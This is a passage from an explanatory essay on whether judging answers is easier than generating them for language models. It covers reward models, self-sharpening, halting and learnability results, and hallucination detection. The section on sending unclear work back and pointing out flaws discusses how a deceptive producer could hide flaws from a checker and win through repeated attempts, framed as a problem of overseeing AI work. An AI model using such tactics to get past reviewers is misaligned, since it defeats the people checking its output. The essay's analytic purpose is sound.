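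A search guided by the right idea may be much easier than brute force. Tao rebuilds the map by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial is the product of three linear factors, any of which can be the linear polynomial, with the other two multiplied to give the quadratic. Three different pairs therefore have the same product, which is why the map sends three points, including the two above, to the same point.

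The counterexample is a favourable case for the view that checking is easier, because one object with the right properties is enough to refute a general claim. A proof of the conjecture would have had to cover every polynomial map. Still, mathematicians could accept the result without trusting Fable or following its reasoning. Since they did not need Fable's own judgement, the example is not evidence that Fable judges better than it generates.

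### A judge that cannot generate

For evidence about models themselves, a useful case is a judge whose verdicts come from its own probabilities as a generator. Models of this kind appear in post-training, where developers use a reward model, a judge that gives answers a score, to steer the generator. An explicit reward model is a language model with a small scoring layer added. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ depends on how much more likely the answer has become since training began:

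$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. Raising an answer's score means raising its probability, so one might expect that such a judge must learn to generate correct answers.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that it does not. Let $C(x)$ be the set of correct answers. The judge can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin $m$ even if

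$$\pi(C(x) \mid x) \;\le\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x) \mid x)\, e^{m/\beta}.$$

The probability of generating a correct answer therefore need not grow by more than a constant factor, so it can remain tiny if it was tiny before training.

In the six-town example, suppose the model initially gives each of the 60 trips the same probability. Training then makes the correct trip twice as likely as each of the others, so it has a probability of 2/61 and each wrong trip has 1/61. The correct trip now scores $\beta \ln 2$ higher than every wrong one, so the model judges trips on this map perfectly, but it still generates a wrong trip 59 times in 61, or about 97 percent of the time.

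Razin and colleagues call a generator efficient if its chance of answering correctly shrinks no faster than polynomially as questions get longer, so that a manageable number of attempts will usually produce a correct answer. In these terms, their result is that training can turn an inefficient generator into a perfect judge without making it an efficient generator.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles with Pythia-1B, a small open model. Each training example contained a graph, an order of its points that formed a cycle, and another order that did not. On new graphs, the implicit reward model gave the correct order the higher score 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent for an explicit one. But the implicit model generated no correct cycles, even for graphs it had trained on.

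The theorem shows only that such judges are possible, not that ordinary training can find one. The experiment showed that it can, for one small model on an artificial task. Choosing between a correct and a wrong order is also easier than deciding whether a single order is correct, because the judge needs no cut-off that works for every graph.

### Why a simpler judge could improve training

Developers often fit a reward model to people's preferences between answers, then use reinforcement learning to make the generator's answers score well. This usually gives better results than direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method that adjusts the generator to fit the same preferences directly. The difference is puzzling because the reward model cannot contain any information about people's preferences that was not already in the data. Swamy and colleagues prove that under idealized conditions,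 with equally flexible judges and generators, both methods lead to the same model. One possible explanation for the difference in practice is that judges are easier to learn than generators.

One study trained Pythia models to summarize text, either directly on preference data or with a reward model learned from the same data. Both methods used the same starting model and optimizer. In the second method, the reward model ranked 25 new summaries for each prompt, and the generator trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second method had an advantage of 10 to 12 percentage points across the amounts of preference data tested. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the new summaries barely helped, which suggests that the advantage did not come from extra training.

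One proposed explanation is that a simple judge narrows the search for a generator. To judge a path through a maze, for example, a model only has to learn that a valid path reaches the goal without crossing a wall. To generate one, it has to know which way to turn at every point. If training tends to find simple judges first, reinforcement learning only has to search among generators that do well by those judges' standards.

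A theorem makes this precise. If the first stage chooses a judge from a restricted set, and the second finds the best generator for that judge without loss, the result is the same as fitting a generator directly from among those that are optimal for some judge in the set. Swamy and colleagues rely on other research on how neural networks learn, not on the theorem, for the claim that real networks find simple judges with less data.

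Their explanation implies that the advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than generating, and they tested this in two ways. For two-word summaries, which need little planning, the longer route gained at most about one percentage point. They then scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human-written reference summary in the same order. A judge that knew the reference well enough to apply this measure could write it out. The longer route gained nothing on this test, even though there was room for improvement, since another round of DPO still helped slightly.

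Another piece of evidence from Swamy and colleagues is disputed. They found that implicit reward models, which are judges built from a generator's probabilities, were less accurate than explicit reward models, and concluded that such judges have to solve the harder problem of generation. Razin and colleagues present a theorem and an experiment that count against this explanation. They found instead that implicit reward models depend more on an answer's exact wording. These models did worse than explicit ones on paraphrased or translated answers, but about as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new to both kinds of judge. The dispute does not affect the results for two-word summaries and ROUGE-L.

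### A model as its own judge

A model may not need a separate judge. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies models that improve by judging their own answers, with no outside feedback. Such a model cannot gain new information, but it may already have information that rarely appears in its ordinary samples.

In their main theory, the judge is the probability that the model gives to a whole answer. This is quick to compute for any given answer, but the most probable answer can be hard to find. Suppose a model begins with "The" 60 percent of the time and "In" 40 percent of the time. "The" leads to ten equally likely endings, while "In" leads to only one. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely word at each step, produces an answer with a probability of 6 percent and misses the one with 40 percent. In the worst case, finding the most likely answer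 is NP-hard.

Huang and colleagues use the term sharpening for training that moves a model's probability towards the answers it rates highest. In one method, the model generates many answers to each question, keeps the most probable, and trains on those. This works only if the best-rated answer turns up often enough. Their measure of this condition, the coverage coefficient, is

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

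where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model, $y^\star(x)$ is its most probable answer to question $x$, and the average is over questions. If that answer has a probability of 50 percent on half the questions and 0.1 percent on the rest, the coefficient is 501, almost entirely because of the second half.

To succeed on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, the method needs a number of samples per question proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon$, up to a logarithmic factor. A matching lower bound shows that any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities must depend on coverage in the worst case. A method that deliberately explores unlikely answers can sometimes avoid this dependence if the family of models has a helpful structure and the best answer is clearly more probable than the next.

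The theory assumes that the most probable answer is a good one. Huang and colleagues tested this assumption on mathematics, logic and science questions. For every model and task, picking the most probable of 50 answers was more accurate than picking one at random. It was also more accurate than greedy decoding in many cases, but not all. They also trained Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini on its own selected answers. The trained model was 19 percent more accurate than the original with greedy decoding on a set of hard mathematics problems, but only 2 percent more accurate on an easier set.

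Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew. In some of these cases, the model was weak and its probabilities were a poor guide to which answers were correct. In others, the most probable answers were short and left out the reasoning.

The 50 answers almost always included a correct one, so a better judge could have picked a correct answer more often. On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though, even guessing 50 times would usually produce the right option.

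### How this fits with the lower bound

In both views, generating is harder than checking. The reduction uses this to derive a lower bound on the generation error, while Leike, Huang and others use it to bring the error down. These aims conflict only where the bound is high, as it is for birthdays that never appeared in training. Ranking many proposed dates with a judge trained on the same text does not help, because the judge has no information about the date either.

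The six-town model is the opposite case. Its probability-threshold classifier accepts the correct trip, which has probability 2/61, and rejects the others, which fall just below the cut-off of 1/59. The IIV error is zero, so the lower bound is uninformative, but the generation error is 97 percent. Drawing trips until the classifier accepts one yields the correct trip after about 30 draws on average.

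This model is badly miscalibrated. If the text contained only correct trips, all its probability would be on the accepted trip, so $\delta$ is 59/61. Pretraining should shrink such a gap if the model is flexible enough, but on a large map it may not be. A model that writes a trip one town at a time must produce the first few towns before there is a complete trip to check. To put most of its probability on correct trips, it would have to identify which beginnings can be completed correctly, which is as hard as the original search.

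Sharpening can make even a well-calibrated model more accurate. Suppose that for each of many people, a model accurately gives one birthday a probability of 60 percent and another 40 percent. If it samples its answers, it is right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52 percent, of the time. If it always gives the likelier date, it is right 60 percent of the time. But the sharpened model is no longer calibrated, because it is completely confident in answers that are right only 60 percent of the time, and $\delta$ rises from 0 to 0.4. The lower bound on the generation error is no higher than zero before or after the change, so it is consistent with the improvement but does not imply it.

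## The case that checking is not easier in general

The Hamiltonian cycle and the Jacobian counterexample are both easy to check. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that such examples are selective. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so examples drawn from it will show that checking is easier than producing. In his view, they don't show that this holds for problems whose solutions are hard to check.

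### Programs that halt

Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Writing one is easy, since a program that only prints "hello" halts. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

To see why, suppose someone had such a procedure. They could use it to write a program, D, that reads the text of any program, runs forever if that program would halt when given its own text, and halts otherwise. Given its own text, D would halt exactly when it ran forever, which is impossible.

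The theorem is about all programs at once, but many individual programs are easy to judge. One commenter on the post noted that a program with no loops and no calls to itself must halt. A checker can also confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but it cannot tell how long to wait before giving up. Another commenter mentioned a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms cannot prove this.

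The producer needs only one halting program and can pick a simple one, while the checker has to judge any program it is given. Similarly, programmers can often keep to techniques they understand when they write code, but when they review someone else's code, they have to follow the techniques that person used.

A third commenter objected that Wentworth had changed the meaning of "generate". In the usual examples from NP, the producer has to solve a problem that someone else sets, such as a map of towns, but in the halting example the producer picks the program. This matters because when a question is fixed and has exactly one right answer, the checker can work out the answer and compare, so checking cannot be much harder than producing.

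That argument fails when a question has many right answers. Someone who can write a program to sort a list may still be unable to tell whether a different program sorts every list correctly, and no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. People often ask language models for code, plans and essays, which also have many right answers, so Wentworth's point applies to these models even though the user sets the task.

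### Code from a contractor

Suppose a client building an app pays a contractor for one component and receives several thousand lines of code. The client wants to know whether the code does what the app needs and whether it has security holes. A careful contractor can avoid many holes by using a simple design and well-tested libraries. But to confirm that the code is secure, the client has to rule out every hole in a design the contractor chose, for every input an attacker might send.

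Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to questions like these. If some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. Formal verification tools can prove that particular code meets a specification, but someone has to write the specification, which can take as much work as writing the code. The proof also does not rule out a hole that the specification fails to exclude.

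People tend to outsource work that they can judge, which may be why checking seems easier in everyday experience. A commenter defending the post argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers do not have to catch every error, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Another commenter replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty.

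The reply is fair, since the two tasks should be compared by the same standard. The same commenter added that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud, not a very high one. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm the missed cases cause. A client may tolerate a few bugs in a photo app but no security flaws in a payment system.

### Sending unclear work back

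The main reply to Wentworth is that a checker does not have to judge every case. One commenter compared the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The producer can easily make a 12-inch pile. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to judge, but the checker can ask for a taller one. Likewise, a checker who receives the program that searches for contradictions can reject it and ask for one that obviously halts.

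A checker for halting can have a false acceptance rate of zero. For example, it could run each program for a million steps and accept only those that stop in that time. It would never accept a program that runs forever, but it would reject some that halt later, so its true acceptance rate would be below 100 percent. Turing's theorem rules out a checker that classifies every program correctly, but it does not rule out this one.

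Sometimes the checker can ask for evidence instead of a simpler product. Another example from the comments concerns semiprimes, which are products of exactly two primes. A producer can make one with hundreds of digits by multiplying two large primes. A checker given only the product would apparently have to factor it, and nobody has published a fast way to do that on ordinary computers. If the producer also supplies the primes, the checker can quickly multiply them and confirm that both are prime. For the semiprime 8,633, the primes are 89 and 97.

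Restricting the form of the work can have the same effect. Many websites do not let users post raw HTML, the code web pages are written in, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. They instead offer a simpler format such as Markdown, which gives users far fewer ways to do damage.

These methods work only if the producer can do the task in a form the checker understands. That is easy for halting programs, but may not be for a new scientific theory or a large piece of software. In those cases, requiring obvious correctness could exclude the most useful work.

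The checker also has to recognise when it does not understand something. It can send confusing work back to the producer, but work that looks clear and contains a hidden flaw will get through. The post's defender argued that an adversary would look for such flaws, so deliberate deception is a greater difficulty than borderline cases. Asking for another attempt can even help a dishonest producer. If a reviewer rejects 80 percent of malicious programs and each attempt has an independent chance of getting past, one attempt succeeds 20 percent of the time, but at least one of ten succeeds about 89 percent of the time. A client can avoid most of this risk by dropping the producer after the first clear sign of malice instead of treating each rejection as an honest mistake.

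### Pointing out the flaw

The commenter with the sand pile accepted that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. An attacker can put all their effort into hiding one flaw, and a defender has to search the whole program to find it. But once someone has found it, others can usually confirm it quickly, so a second AI system could do the searching, as in Leike's plan.

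Another participant objected that this only lets people confirm that a flaw is present. People can fix each flaw the second system reports, but eventually it will report none, and they will have to decide whether to believe the program is safe. Their confidence then depends on how good the system is at finding flaws and whether it reports all those it finds.

The two sides also disagreed about how often a flaw is still hard to recognise after someone points it out. The more optimistic commenter asked for an example from software. The post's defender replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare.

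The optimist answered that researchers could look for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and see how the difficulty grows. In software, someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking into the system, even if nobody else follows the reasoning. The optimist had also looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and thought laypeople could recognise those attacks fairly quickly once shown the flaw. These are good answers for software, but they help less with a plan whose failure would show only years later, or would do too much damage to risk a test.

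In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano believes checking solutions is generally easy in some sense, which is a stronger claim than that checking is easier than producing them. A comment on the post argues that the difference matters because people cannot safely outsource aligning an AI system if even one of its properties is both necessary for human survival and hard to check. This holds even if most other properties are easy to check. The argument does not require checking to be harder than producing, so it can succeed even if Wentworth's original claim is wrong.

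### Learning from valid examples alone

Turing's theorem is about the limits of what a program can compute. In a separate theory, producing and checking differ in a similar way even for learners with unlimited computing power, because valid examples alone may not contain enough information.

The theory goes back to E. Mark Gold's work in 1967. A "language" in this theory is any set of strings, so it can represent all the valid outputs of a model. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages and knows that one of them is the true language, $K$. An adversary shows the learner members of $K$ one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, but must eventually show every member. The learner sees no invalid examples and gets no feedback on its own answers.

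In identification in the limit, the learner guesses after each example which candidate is $K$. It succeeds if every guess is right from some point on, though it does not have to detect when it has reached that point. For example, suppose $K$ consists of the positive multiples of some unknown number. The learner can guess that the unknown number is the smallest one it has seen so far. The unknown number is the smallest in $K$ and must eventually appear, and from then on every guess is right.

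Gold proved that identification is impossible for many other lists of candidates, including the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. In 1980, Dana Angluin showed exactly when identification is possible. Each candidate $L$ must have a finite "tell-tale" set of members, which a program can list, such that no candidate containing the whole tell-tale is a proper subset of $L$. Without a tell-tale, the learner can never safely guess $L$, because a smaller candidate might always fit the same examples.

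In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's setting but changed the task. After each example, the learner has to output a string it has not been shown. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are valid. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages, including lists for which identification is impossible.

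One example uses sequences of evenly spaced integers, which either start somewhere and increase forever or extend forever in both directions. Suppose the learner sees 7 and 10. The spacing must be 1 or 3, so 13, 16, 19 and so on are valid either way. The learner can continue forever without knowing the spacing or whether the sequence includes anything below 7. But an adversary can prevent it from ever determining which sequence is the true one. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that a generator only has to stay within some infinite safe part of the language, while an identifier has to find the language's whole boundary. A programmer who sticks to familiar techniques benefits from the same difference.

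The general algorithm also handles cases where a safe part is harder to find. A candidate is consistent if it contains every example so far. At step $t$, the algorithm goes through the first $t$ candidates and keeps each consistent one that lies inside all the consistent candidates before it. Each candidate it keeps therefore lies inside the one kept before it. The algorithm then outputs a new string from the last candidate kept.

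This works because any candidate before $K$ on the list that lacks some member of $K$ becomes inconsistent once that member appears. After finitely many steps, the only consistent candidates before $K$ are those that contain all of $K$, so the algorithm keeps $K$. Any candidate it keeps later on the list is a subset of $K$. The last candidate it keeps is therefore $K$ or a subset of it, and every string in it is valid, but the algorithm never determines whether that candidate is all of $K$.

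The generator may also produce strings from an ever narrower part of $K$. This helps explain why the result does not conflict with Kalai and colleagues' reduction. A generator that narrows its output in this way can avoid errors by giving up the calibration that their lower bound relies on.

### Detecting whether a model errs

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that detecting errors is as hard as identification. The paper represents a model by the set $G$ of everything it can output. A detector sees examples from $K$, as in Gold's setting, and can also ask whether the model can produce a particular string. After each example, the detector must say whether $G$ contains any error, and it succeeds if its answers are right from some point on. Under this definition, a list of candidates has a detector that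 always succeeds if and only if identification is possible for that list.

One direction of the proof is straightforward. A detector can run an identification algorithm, whose guesses eventually settle on $K$, and check a growing set of strings against the current guess. It reports an error if the model can produce any of these strings that falls outside the guess. Its verdict stays correct once the guess is right and the set includes at least one of the model's errors, if there are any.

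The other direction turns a detector into an identifier. Examples eventually eliminate every candidate that lacks some member of $K$. The remaining wrong candidates contain all of $K$ plus strings outside it, so no number of valid examples will contradict them. The identifier therefore runs the detector on each candidate as if the candidate were a model's set of outputs. The detector eventually reports an error for each candidate with extra strings and the identifier drops it, so $K$ becomes the first candidate left on the list.

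### The missing number

Generation can be trivial when detection is impossible. Suppose, for example, that the valid outputs are either all the whole numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) or all of them except one unknown number. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) uses almost the same example, but includes the negative integers.

A generator can output the smallest number that has not yet appeared in the examples or in its own output. It never repeats a number, and at most one number is invalid, so it makes at most one mistake.

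Now consider a model that can output every whole number. The detector has to decide whether this model can make an error, which is true exactly when a number is missing from the valid set. Suppose that some detector always settles on the right verdict. An adversary can defeat it as follows:

1. Show 1, 2, 3 and so on, but leave out 0. If this continued forever, 0 would be the missing number, so the detector must report an error at some point.
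2. Suppose it does so after 57. Show 0, leave out 58, and continue with 59, 60 and so on. If this continued forever, 58 would be the missing number, so the detector must report an error again at some later point.
3. When it does, show 58, leave out the next number, and continue in the same way forever.

The adversary eventually shows every number it left out, so the valid set is all the whole numbers. The model therefore can't make an error, but the detector reports an error infinitely many times and never settles on the right verdict. Angluin's condition fails here too. Any finite set of whole numbers is also contained in a smaller candidate that lacks some number outside that set, so "all whole numbers" has no tell-tale.

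The theorem requires a detector to succeed in every case, which is a high standard. A detector that always reports an error would be right whichever number was missing, and wrong only if none was missing. Most users would also not mind a single possible error among infinitely many outputs. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could do better if it only had to report errors above some chosen density.

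The verdict also covers everything a model can output, which is different from judging one output at a time. A judge can say that the number 58 is "invalid" until it appears among the examples and "valid" afterwards. Since 58 will eventually appear if and only if it is valid, the judge settles on the right verdict. This works for any list of candidates. But the judge rejects every valid output it has not yet seen, so it is useless for judging anything new.

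Even when detection is possible, it can take arbitrarily long. In another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, the valid strings are either all strings or only those of even length. A generator that outputs only even-length strings is correct from the start in either case. A detector judging a model that can output any string can report an error until it receives a valid string of odd length. Its verdict will eventually be right, but an adversary can present any number of even-length strings before the first odd one.

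### What labelled errors add

In the missing-number example, one labelled error is enough to establish that the model can make errors. If a reliable source labels 58 as invalid, no later example can change that conclusion.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that labels help in general. In their second theorem, the detector eventually sees every possible string, each correctly labelled as valid or invalid. It reports no error until it finds a string that is labelled invalid and that the model can produce. Such a string eventually appears if the model can make an error, and otherwise the detector is right from the start. This works for every countable list of candidates, including all those for which detection from valid examples alone is impossible.

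Labels also help generators. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, show that a generator given labelled examples of errors can eventually stop making errors without giving up breadth, again for every countable list.

Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people who rate a model's answers tell it which ones are bad. A collection of true statements lacks this information. The theorem does support the idea that such information can make an otherwise impossible task possible, but describing expert feedback as "fundamentally necessary" is too strong, because other kinds of information can help too. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes work by Peng and colleagues in which the learner also sees the steps by which a machine accepts each valid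 string. This makes identification possible for much broader classes of languages, and a detector could then compare a model's outputs with the identified language.

The theorem also assumes far more feedback than people can give. Its detector waits for someone to label an error that the model can make, rather than learning a general rule for recognising errors. If the missing number is one million and someone labels the numbers in order from 0, the detector gives the wrong verdict throughout the first million labels. Human raters usually judge answers the model has produced, which directs their effort towards its likely errors, but they can label only a small share of what it might say. A practical detector therefore has to generalise from the labelled errors to others, and the theorem does not show that it can.

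Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs, and whether detection is still possible when some labels are wrong. The second question matters especially for human feedback, because raters who accept a convincing wrong answer give it the same label as a correct one.

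## Which judgement the lower bound is about

Kalai and colleagues' lower bound concerns only the judgement made by applying a threshold of $1/|E|$ to the probabilities a model assigns when generating answers, not the model's verdict when someone asks whether an answer is right.

The preprint says that generation "implicitly requires answering 'Is this valid' about each candidate response", where "implicitly" means that the answer lies in how the generator spreads its probability. This is easy to miss because the wording sounds like a question put to the model.

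Suppose a company runs a perfect judge alongside a birthday generator, such as a program that checks each proposed date against a civil register. This does not change the generator's probabilities, so its generation error, its IIV error, $\delta$ and the lower bound all stay the same. They would also stay the same if the judge approved every date. A judge can change what users see if it blocks or selects answers, and it can change the generator if developers train on its verdicts. Either change produces a new distribution over outputs, with its own error rates and its own lower bound.

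### Ignorance that no classifier can overcome

A judge's performance is still related to the lower bound when the same missing information affects both. For birthdays absent from the training data, every possible classifier has an expected IIV error of one half, whether it uses the generator's probabilities or the verdicts of a judge trained on the same text. But a judge's poor performance does not by itself imply that the generator errs, because the judge may be misreading the question or leaning towards "yes".

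The obstacle can also be a lack of computing power. Kalai and colleagues apply their theorem to questions that ask a model to decrypt a message. If a fast, calibrated model answered these reliably, its probabilities could be used to check quickly whether a proposed decryption is right. Secure encryption rules out such a quick check for anyone without the key, so the model must decline to answer or make errors.

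For most questions there is no such proof that classification is hard. Haupt (2025), in *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*, accepted that $\delta$ and $|V|/|E|$ are small, but was less sure about the claim that classification is hard. To settle this, someone would have to measure the IIV error from the generator's probabilities, because asking a chatbot to label statements true or false tests a different classifier. For free text, it is unclear how to count the possible errors, and the probability cut-off depends on that count.

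### What a reliable generator contains

Rearranging the theorem gives an upper limit on the IIV error:

$$\text{err}_{\text{IIV}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{err} + \frac{|V|}{|E|} + \delta\right).$$

Therefore, if a generator rarely errs, is close to calibrated and faces questions with far fewer valid answers than wrong ones, it must contain a good classifier. For example, if a birthday model has a generation error of 2 percent and a $\delta$ of 0.01, and "I don't know" counts as a second valid answer, its probability-threshold classifier misclassifies at most about 1.8 percent of the IIV test, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

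All three conditions matter. The model that always declines, even though the training text usually gives the date, has a generation error of zero because it never says anything false. But its $\delta$ is 0.8, so the inequality allows an IIV error of up to 40.3 percent. The actual error is 40 percent, which means the model's probabilities are a poor guide to which dates are correct.

The condition on the number of valid answers fails for true-or-false questions. Each question has one possible error, so the cut-off is $1/1$, which no probability can exceed. The classifier therefore rejects every answer, even when the generator is always right, and gets half the test wrong. The theorem's cut-off is the only cause of this failure, since a cut-off of one half would sort this generator's answers perfectly.

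### Why a good classifier is not enough

The converse fails, as the model that splits its probability equally between the correct birthday and 15 June shows. Assume that the training text always gives the date, so that there is one valid answer and 364 errors. The model's IIV error is then 1/728, or about 0.14 percent. All the real text and all the model's outputs fall on the two accepted dates, so $\delta$ is zero. The lower bound is

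$$2 \cdot \frac{1}{728} - \frac{1}{364} - 0 = 0,$$

yet half the outputs are wrong.

The same arithmetic works for a model that spreads its probability equally over more dates, one of which is correct:

| Equally likely dates | Generation error | IIV error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.14% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 99% | 13.6% | 26.9% |
| 363 | 99.7% | 49.7% | 99.2% |

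The lower bound is close to the true error only when the model has ruled out almost no possible answers. A model that has narrowed the possible dates to ten does well on the IIV test but still gives a wrong date nine times in ten.

This happens because the IIV test draws its errors at random, while a generator makes the errors to which it assigns the most probability. Moving the cut-off would not help separate the two-date model's correct answers from its errors, because the model assigns both dates the same probability.

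This difference also explains why the theorem's cut-off is so low. Suppose a model gives 15 June a well-calibrated probability of 1 percent. A sensible judge using that probability would say no if asked whether the birthday is 15 June. The probability-threshold classifier uses the same probability but accepts the date, because 1 percent is more than 1/364. It is right to do so on the IIV test, because the correct date makes up half the test and any particular wrong date makes up only 1/728 of it. When 15 June comes up on the test, the odds that it is correct are therefore $0.01 \times \tfrac12$ to $0.99 \times \tfrac{1}{728}$, or about 3.7 to 1. But when the model itself answers "15 June", it is correct only one time in a hundred.

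### Common answers and correct answers

When a question has several right answers, a judge's score for an answer should differ from the generator's probability of producing it. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, give the example of naming a noble gas. They count both helium and oganesson as correct, so a good judge should accept both, but a generator will say "helium" far more often. Similarly, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same thing, but "heart attack" is much more common.

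They work out how the two numbers would be related in an idealized agent. The agent has a probability for each possible set of correct answers, and it never gives an answer that it takes to be wrong. Let $p_V(y)$ be its probability that answer $y$ is valid, $p_G(y)$ its probability of producing $y$ when asked for a correct answer, and $p_{G'}(y)$ its probability of producing $y$ when asked for an incorrect one. Then

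$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1-p_V(y)} = \frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)} \cdot r(y).$$

The factor $r(y)$ compares how readily the agent picks $y$ as a wrong answer when it believes $y$ is wrong with how readily it picks $y$ as a right answer when it believes $y$ is right. If these choices depend only on the answer's general frequency, $r(y)$ is about 1.

Suppose the agent is 99 percent sure that helium is a noble gas and equally sure that oganesson is. Asked for a noble gas, it says "helium" 39.6 percent of the time and "oganesson" 0.099 percent of the time. Asked for something that is not a noble gas, it says "helium" 0.4 percent of the time and "oganesson" 0.001 percent. It says "helium" 400 times as often as "oganesson" in both cases, but for each gas the ratio of the first probability to the second is 99 to 1, which matches the agent's confidence.

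If the possible errors are the other 111 chemical elements, the theorem's cut-off is about 0.9 percent. The probability-threshold classifier rejects oganesson, which the agent would accept if asked. This hardly affects the IIV error, because the test samples valid answers in the same proportions as real text. If one text in a thousand names oganesson, rejecting it adds 0.05 percentage points to the error.

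Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that language models are not agents of this kind. Models also depart from the ideal in other ways. For example, one instruction asked for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. The model gave a higher probability to a short, generic email with too few placeholders than to one that followed the instruction, but it judged both correctly when asked. Training a model so that its frequency-corrected probabilities rank answers in the same order as its verdicts raised the correlation between the two by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) uses a similar correction to measure confidence in a claim, by comparing how likely the claim is under factual and non-factual conditions.

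These complications don't arise with birthdays. If there is one correct date, one way to write it and no option to decline, the ideal agent generates a date with the same probability it assigns to that date being correct. Any difference between these probabilities in a real model is then an inconsistency.

### Experiments on probabilities and verdicts

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) ran an early test of the asked judge in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed models a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability the models gave to "true". They first used multiple-choice questions, pairing each correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong option, which resembles the IIV test. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated except for some overconfidence at the extremes.

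Judging its own answers was harder for the model. Without worked examples in the prompt, its probabilities were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50 percent. For models of every size, the answers of smaller models were easier to sort. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie near its boundary between valid and invalid, as one would expect from the two-date example. Judgements of short answers improved when the prompt also listed five answers the model had sampled for the same question. The list may have helped because it roughly indicates the generator's distribution.

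These tests did not compare the model's verdict with the probability it gave the answer. Hu and Levy (2023) made that comparison for grammar and word choice in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. For example, they measured whether a model gave "arrow" a higher probability than "interview" after "The archer released the", and also asked it which word was more likely to come next. In six models, the largest from the GPT-3.5 series, the probabilities nearly always did at least as well as the models' answers to such questions. The further a question was from plain next-word prediction, the more weakly the answers correlated with the probabilities.

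Small models may have trouble with the question itself. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) supports this explanation, as does a larger comparison by Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Models below 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared sentence probabilities, while larger models did better when asked about grammaticality.

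Greater accuracy did not bring close agreement between the two methods. Their Cohen's kappa was about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between the strengths of the two preferences never exceeded 0.25, but this figure comes from the 294 pairs on which models disagreed most, where a low correlation is expected. Song and colleagues also found that a model's verdicts predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a near-twin, such as the same design trained from a different random start. The verdicts contained information about grammar, but the study found no sign that this information came from the model's access to its own probabilities.

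A grammatical sentence can be false, and a sentence can be improbable for many reasons other than bad grammar. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to factual validity by testing models on what category a thing belongs to. Google's small Gemma-2-2B answered yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". For olives, "fruit" was its most likely continuation, yet it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

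Across all the candidate categories, the correlation between the model's two scores was 0.76. Much of this came from both scores being higher for correct answers. The correlation was 0.55 among correct answers alone and 0.45 among wrong answers alone. For synonyms, it was 0.58 overall, 0.33 among correct answers and 0.37 among wrong answers. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) uses an older measure, based on whether a model accepts the answer it has just given. A judge that always says yes would get a perfect score on the simple form of this measure, so the paper adds randomness to one of the two questions.

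*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence that models express in words with how much five sampled answers differ in meaning, so paraphrases do not count as different answers. The strength of the association varied with the task and the model. It was usually stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions, and stronger for trivia than for questions about a conversation.

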